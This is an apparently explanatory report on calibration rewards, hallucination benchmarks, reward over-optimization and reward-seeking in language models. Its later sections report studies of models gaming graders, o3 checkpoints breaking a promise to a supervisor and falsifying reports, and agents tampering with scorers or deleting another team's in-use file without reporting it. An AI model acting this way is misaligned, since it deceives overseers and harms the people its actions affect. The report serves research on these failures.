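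The same incentive exists in RLVR, where "I don't know" typically earns zero, the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a model declines half the time and otherwise guesses, with a 25% chance of being right. Its mean reward is 0.125, so declining has an advantage of −0.125 and guessing has an average advantage of +0.125, and training therefore makes declining rarer. Consistent with this, Damani and colleagues cite a benchmark on which training for reasoning often made models worse at declining questions they couldn't answer.

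### What the grading argument leaves out

Kalai and colleagues' proof that guessing beats declining shows the best strategy for a test-taker who knows the grading rule. It doesn't show how much of a model's guessing comes from benchmarks, and they didn't test this by training models under different grading rules. A benchmark influences a model only if developers train or select models to do well on it.

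The same paper gives several reasons why models produce false answers in the first place, which grading can't explain. One is that some facts follow no pattern and are rare in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen once to estimate how often new ones will turn up. The result assumes the rough calibration that pretraining produces. A post-trained model could avoid these errors by declining to answer.

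Other errors come from false statements in the training data or from a model's limited abilities. When asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. A penalty for wrong answers might teach DeepSeek-V3 to decline the question, but it wouldn't improve the model's counting.

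A stated threshold also works only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right. The model in the earlier sharpening example has 93% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The model would answer every question and average 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points per question, while declining them all would score zero.

Encouraging models to abstain can also make them decline answerable questions. In a test with 50 items, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that instructing GPT-4o to abstain when it lacked evidence eliminated answers it should have withheld, but the model declined 10% of the answerable items.

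### A penalty that makes honesty optimal

A stated confidence level gives users more information than a decision to answer or decline, but training has to reward the right number. PPO-C doesn't quite do this because its reward adjustment is linear in stated confidence. For any response likely to score above average, stating 100% confidence therefore always earns a higher expected reward than stating a lower number such as 70%.

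A squared penalty works better. Let q be the stated confidence and p the true chance that the answer is right. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so on average it is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the one before it is smallest when q = p. If p is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.26 for 93% and 0.30 for 100%. This penalty is called the Brier score. Scoring rules that make honesty optimal in this way are called proper.

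On its own, the Brier score has a loophole. A model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty. Damani and colleagues close it by adding a point for a right answer:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

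Some proper scoring rules can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than the best available one. The logarithmic penalty, which is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, also makes honest confidence optimal for a given answer. But if the best available answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gives zero. Under the Brier version, the same honest answer gives an expected reward of 0.09.

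The Brier version is also an average of Kalai and colleagues' tests. Suppose a model answers whenever its stated confidence q is above the threshold t, and we multiply each score by 1 − t. A right answer then earns 1 − t, and a wrong one loses t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives 2q − q² and −q², the rewards in Damani and colleagues' formula. This reward therefore trains a model for every threshold at once, although the model always gives an answer and the user applies the threshold.

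### Training with calibration rewards

Damani and colleagues used their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), to train the base model Qwen2.5-7B to reason, answer, analyze its uncertainty and then state a confidence. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which come with paragraphs of evidence. For two-thirds of these questions, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so high confidence was often unwarranted. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained models on both sets of questions with ordinary RLVR.

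| Training and test | Accuracy: base | RLVR | RLCR | ECE: base | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, same subject | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, five other datasets | 47.8% | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

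RLCR greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. Unlike Leng and colleagues' methods on CommonsenseQA, it also improved ranking. On HotpotQA, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.69 with RLCR and 0.50 with RLVR. A model that claimed to be 100% sure of every answer would get the same HotpotQA figures as RLVR.

On the tasks RLVR trained the model for, ECE fell below the base model's because accuracy rose closer to the model's high confidence. On other datasets, accuracy rose less and ECE increased.

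The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Prompting the RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long as with the analysis.

A separate model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07. In mathematics it matched RLCR's ECE and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. However, RLCR needs only one model, and its calibration carried over better to other datasets in most comparisons. Adding a short round of SFT before RLCR also raised its AUROC in mathematics to 0.78, but accuracy on other datasets fell to 43.8%, below the base model's.

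An ECE above 0.20 on unfamiliar tasks is still high. The RLCR model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, so its confidences added up to more than 100%. These experiments cover only one model size and only questions with checkable answers.

A successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the reward of correctness minus squared error but also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. The idea is to use doubts about the reasoning to make the model's confidence in the answer more accurate.

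### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The test reports accuracy and a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. Every question has an answer, so the rate doesn't measure how models respond to unanswerable questions.

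Hallucination rates differ widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November 2026 rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026) gives a rate of 4.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but it is a second-hand news report of the company's data.

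The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. GPT-6.2 Astra has a high rate, but its accuracy on the test was the second highest, behind Claude Fable 5.2. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate in the rankings on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, at 1%.

The hallucination rate also doesn't measure calibration. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence each time and gets 90 right. Its calibration is perfect, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it answered all ten of the questions it didn't get right instead of declining them. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero, even if it would have claimed to be certain of every answer.

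A lower rate doesn't even guarantee that the answers a model does give are more reliable:

| Hypothetical model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, guesses often | 65 | 21 | 14 | 60% | 24% |
| Knows little, usually declines | 20 | 16 | 64 | 20% | 44% |

To measure calibration, a test would also have to record the model's confidence in each answer. Repeating the questions with different stated confidence thresholds would show whether the model abstains on the right ones.

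Some leaderboards now give credit for declining, as Kalai and colleagues recommended. In Artificial Analysis' main index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations counts for another 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the model that declines would get 6 + 5 = 11 index points, while the one that guesses would get 7 + 0 = 7, despite having more right answers. The credit can affect real rankings, since Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations. But a developer could also raise the score of a model that guesses often by training it to decline more, without making it any better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

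## Reward exploitation as optimization pressure grows

Credit for declining to answer is a proxy reward, which measures the true goal imperfectly. A little training on a proxy usually helps, because behavior that scores well on the proxy mostly serves the goal too. Over-optimization begins when the proxy score keeps rising but performance on the true goal stops improving.

### A rise and then a fall

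The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true quality of a response and X is the reward model's error. Suppose the yellowing houseplant stands in a dark corner, so "Too little light" is the most useful answer. The reward model scores three of the answers correctly but badly overrates "Spider mites", perhaps because that answer sounds expert.

| Answer | Reference probability | True quality V | Error X | Proxy reward U |
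|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much water | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Too little light | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Poor soil | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spider mites | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The exponential tilt toward this proxy gives:

| β | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality | Probability of "Spider mites" | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.65 | 0.60 | 5% | 0 |
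| 1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 7% | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 30% | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 55% | 1.50 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.10 | over 99.9% | 2.99 |

The reward model is the same in every row. At first, probability moves mostly from mediocre answers to the best one, "Too little light". Once the mediocre answers are rare, the proxy reward can't rise much further unless probability moves from "Too little light" to "Spider mites".

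As 1/β increases, mean true quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true quality V and the reward U under the current tilt. The proof is the same as for the mean reward, which changes at a rate equal to the reward's variance. Since U = V + X, the covariance is Var(V) + Cov(V, X). At the reference model it is 0.046 − 0.023 = 0.023, so mean quality rises at first. The covariance reaches zero near β = 0.18, where mean quality peaks, and is −0.015 at β = 0.1, so quality is falling there.

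Reward models give higher scores to confident wording, which is an error of this kind. The wedding-party model is a more extreme case because its reward measured only positive sentiment.

### The cost of picking the best of n

Over-optimization can happen without training. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a model generates n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. We can calculate how far this selection moves the output distribution.

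Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's responses that score lower. An ordinary sample is equally likely to land at any rank. The best of n samples lands near u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the KL divergence from the original model is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹), or

log n + (n − 1) × average of log u

For the best of n samples, the average of log u is −1/n. The KL divergence is therefore log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.9375 ≈ 1.84 nats. For large n, doubling the number of samples adds only about 0.69 nats.

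The formula assumes that no two responses tie. With only four houseplant answers, ties are common, and the actual KL for n = 16 is 1.51 nats. True quality peaks at 0.68 for the best of 4 and falls to 0.45 for the best of 16, because "Spider mites" appears at least once in 56% of sets of 16.

### Over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in real models. Collecting human judgments at every level of optimization would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimized language models against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

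They describe the gain in gold reward with two formulas, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method:

- Best-of-n: d(a − bd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, or 4 nats, reached at about 150 samples. By 16 nats, the whole gain would be gone. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

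The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The other formula can't hold for very small amounts of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and larger ones led to higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both constants, *a* and *b*, changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every size, so a larger reward model helped by lowering *b*, which delays the decline.

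The amount of data mattered too, and reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or damage, so a KL budget that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

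If quality V and error X were independent and normally distributed, the tilt would raise mean quality by Var(V)/β and mean error by Var(X)/β. Mean quality would never fall, so to explain the decline, the real errors must be related to quality or have a different distribution.

The gold model's scores don't show how people would react, but earlier work had found the same pattern with human judges. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained summarizers against a reward model with KL penalties of different strengths. People preferred the summaries from lightly optimized models, but heavy optimization made the summaries worse even as the reward model predicted that people would like them more.

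### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, they prove that the true reward can rise by at most

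σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

When K is the smaller term, this is the √(2V × KL) gain calculated earlier, with V as the variance. The other term reflects the limited number of responses the data can cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about 2pM of these are relevant to a new prompt. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is typically at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

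With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the limit from the data is 3.9 standard deviations, and increasing the KL budget beyond 7.6 nats can't raise it. Ten times as much data would raise the limit only to 4.5. Developers should therefore increase the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold reward each proxy could produce on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line fitted the best-of-n peaks much better when plotted against √(log M) (R² = 0.992) than against √M (0.803) or M (0.571). Tilting gave nearly the same results as best-of-n.

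The evidence is strong for slow growth but weaker for the square root. A linear function of log M fitted the same peaks with an R² of 0.990, and it fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the smallest proxy was trained on noisy labels. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better when the labels were noise-free.

The theory also can't fully explain the experiment. It assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset, while the experiment's reward models had to score new responses to new prompts. The researchers reweighted or selected from 8,192 existing responses to each prompt instead of training language models against the proxies, so the rule still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

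### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty limits how much probability can move, but if the errors in the proxy reward are large enough, moving a tiny amount of probability can still raise that reward enormously. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this happens depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose we alter a model so that a response with a proxy reward above t appears with probability 1/t. This adds about 1 point to the mean reward, whatever t is. The cost in KL depends on how often the reference model already writes such responses:

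| Reward threshold t | New probability | KL if the original probability is 1/t² | KL if it is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0059 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.000013 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail (1/t²), the extra point becomes almost free as t grows. With the exponential tail, it always costs about 1 nat.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some models have an arbitrarily high mean reward and almost no KL from the reference model. If the error is heavy-tailed but true quality isn't, these models are hardly better than the reference model, because quality can't improve much with such a small KL. With a heavy-tailed proxy reward, the average of exp(U/β) under the reference model is also infinite for every β, so Z is infinite, the tilt is undefined, and no optimal distribution exists.

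Light tails protect true quality only if other conditions also hold. Kwa and colleagues prove that mean quality can grow without limit as β shrinks if quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper bound. In the houseplant example, quality and error aren't independent, because the only large error belongs to the worst answer. True quality therefore collapses even though the errors can't exceed 0.9.

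In a test of a real reward model, Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. It was less clear whether the scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens had light tails.

They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. A model that used the best one in 1% of its responses would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats, but its mean reward would rise by less than 0.03. Selecting high-scoring responses gains far more reward per nat, so these sequences don't provide the reward increases at almost no divergence that the theorem describes.

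These tests are reassuring for the two reward models examined, but they can't rule out heavy tails elsewhere. A sample of 16,000 would probably miss an error that occurs once in a million responses. The tests also measure the whole reward rather than the error alone, although the error is unlikely to have heavy tails if the reward doesn't.

Capping the reward removes the heavy tail. In RLVR, for example, no response normally earns more than 1. But if a faulty checker gives a wrong answer a reward of 1, training can still make that answer common.

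### Labeling the responses that training would favor

Experts can check some responses and correct a faulty reward before training, but they may not find the problem if they check only typical responses. In the houseplant example, eight samples from the reference model have a 66% chance of containing no "Spider mites". For eight samples from the tilted model at β = 0.05, that chance is only about 0.2%.

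Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, turn this idea into a method called envelope sampling. It chooses which responses experts should label when an AI judge supplies the reward:

1. Find the distribution that training against the current judge would produce.
2. Consider every reward function within a chosen distance of the judge's, and the tilt toward each one.
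3. For each response, take the highest probability that any of these tilts gives it. Rescale these values to sum to 1. The result is the envelope.
4. Have experts label samples from the envelope, and use the labels to correct the judge.
5. Train the original model against the corrected judge.

In practice, steps 2 and 3 reduce to a formula that gives extra weight to the rarer responses in the judge-optimized distribution. A program can sample from the envelope by drawing responses from the judge-optimized model and rejecting some of them.

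The guarantee concerns regret, which is how far the final model falls below the best possible score on the RLHF objective with the true reward. Regret is at most

C/(2β) × variance of the judge's remaining error

where the variance is over the distribution that supplied the labels. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which any of the tilts in step 2 makes a response more common than it is among the labeled samples. If labels come from the reference model and one possible tilt raises "Spider mites" from 5% to 55%, C is at least 11. No labeling distribution has a smaller worst-case C than the envelope.

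The guarantee applies to an upper bound on regret, so the envelope may not minimize regret itself. The guarantee also assumes that both the true reward and the corrected judge lie within the chosen distance of the original judge, which developers usually can't verify.

In a simplified case, the judge overrates K bad responses and each label corrects only one response. If the base model produces one of these K responses with total probability ε, finding and correcting them all takes on the order of (K/ε) log K labels when sampling from the base model, but only K log K when sampling from the envelope. No other sampling method has a lower order of growth than the envelope.

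In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra replaced the experts, and another model rewrote the judge's scoring instructions after seeing eight labeled notes.

| Model | Notes with at least three invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
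| Trained after labeling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labeling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but the quality score was barely better than the untrained model's. The researchers averaged over only three training runs, and no physicians rated the notes.

The other test used trivia questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The base model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and tilting it toward the judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels from the base model's own answers, but it was 2.1% with the same number from the envelope.

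Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated these tilts exactly instead of training a model, so their test isolates the effect of choosing different labels. Real training may not reach the tilt. Labeling samples directly from the judge-optimized model is simpler, but they found the envelope's extra weighting necessary when the judge overrates several bad responses by different amounts.

### From rewarded responses to reward-seeking

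The tilt can explain why true quality rises and then falls, why heavy-tailed errors are dangerous, and why it helps to label responses that training would favor. But it takes the reward for each response as given and treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't predict what a model will do on tasks it never trained on. A model that learns to pass faulty tests in one programming task might learn only that trick, or it might learn a general strategy of finding out what the grader rewards.

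Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, try to detect this general strategy, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. The researchers therefore put the two in conflict:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as articles and memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite.
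2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Fine-tune another copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare their styles.

Changing only the grader's preference didn't work, because models often inferred that other people shared it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, since a model might recognize the test. They checked the method on three models, training one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in nearly every comparison, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader.

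They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it unlikely that later checkpoints were simply better at learning from documents. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

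In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could finish the task only by using that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when the grader favored finishing | Broke promise when the grader favored honesty | Difference in log-odds |
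|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended much more on what the documents said about the grader. The large effect came from the documents about a grader that favored honesty, which made it keep its promise. The documents about a grader that favored finishing didn't make it more dishonest than it had been before reading any documents, when it already broke its promise at a rate close to 87%. A second honesty test, in which the model could falsify a report, also showed a small difference for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

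The tilt could explain why o3 learned to please graders on its training tasks. But the documents didn't change any reward and the researchers didn't reward either choice, so explaining these results also requires assuming that the model carried over from training a tendency to act on information about graders.

Training a model to cheat on tests also seems to make it shift further toward the grader's preferred coding style. The average shift was 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

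In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result in an open model by comparing Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but didn't find the effect. Reward-seeking may appear only in larger models or after more reinforcement learning, or something specific to o3's training may have produced it. One production run and one open model are too few to show how common it is.

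### Why varied training might favor it

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research also contributed. Arguments about how traits spread are mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to test them with measurements.

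An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, though this idea needs testing. In its toy model, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate even when it started out very rare.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either with a habit that works only there or with a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. The general strategy starts out 1,000 times less likely than each habit. Each of 1,000 training updates uses one environment and adds 0.01 to the logits of both strategies that work there.

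| Number of environments | Increase in the general strategy's logit | Increase in each habit's logit | Final share of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 89% |

Every environment reinforces the general strategy, while each habit gets only its own environment's share of the updates.

The same argument applies to doing what the user asked, which also works in many environments. Reward-seeking has an advantage over it only where graders reward something users don't want, so fixing faulty graders should help even if training remains varied. The o3 experiment can't test the hypothesis about variety, because it compared stages of one run and didn't vary the mix of training tasks.

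### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures cheating directly. Its reward-hacking test gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which they cheat. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

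The table combines rates from the tracker with figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the results.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
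| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may not mean much, because a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to explain this way.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so models shouldn't have trained on them. Cheating on these items therefore requires some generalization from training, whether of particular tricks or of a broader strategy. The rates don't show which, and they don't distinguish a model that aims to do the task properly from a reward-seeking one that expects graders to punish cheating. Højmark and colleagues' method could help separate these two kinds of model, but it requires fine-tuning the model.

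In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported higher cheating rates for several earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models in its cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. The institute counted as cheating any action that broke the rules or went beyond the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. Gray Swan tested different models on different tasks, so the lower rates in December don't show that cheating has declined.

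According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute attributes much of the variation in cheating to how developers train their models, including alignment training, and not just to capability. Gray Swan's results are consistent with this, since GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models and cheated least.
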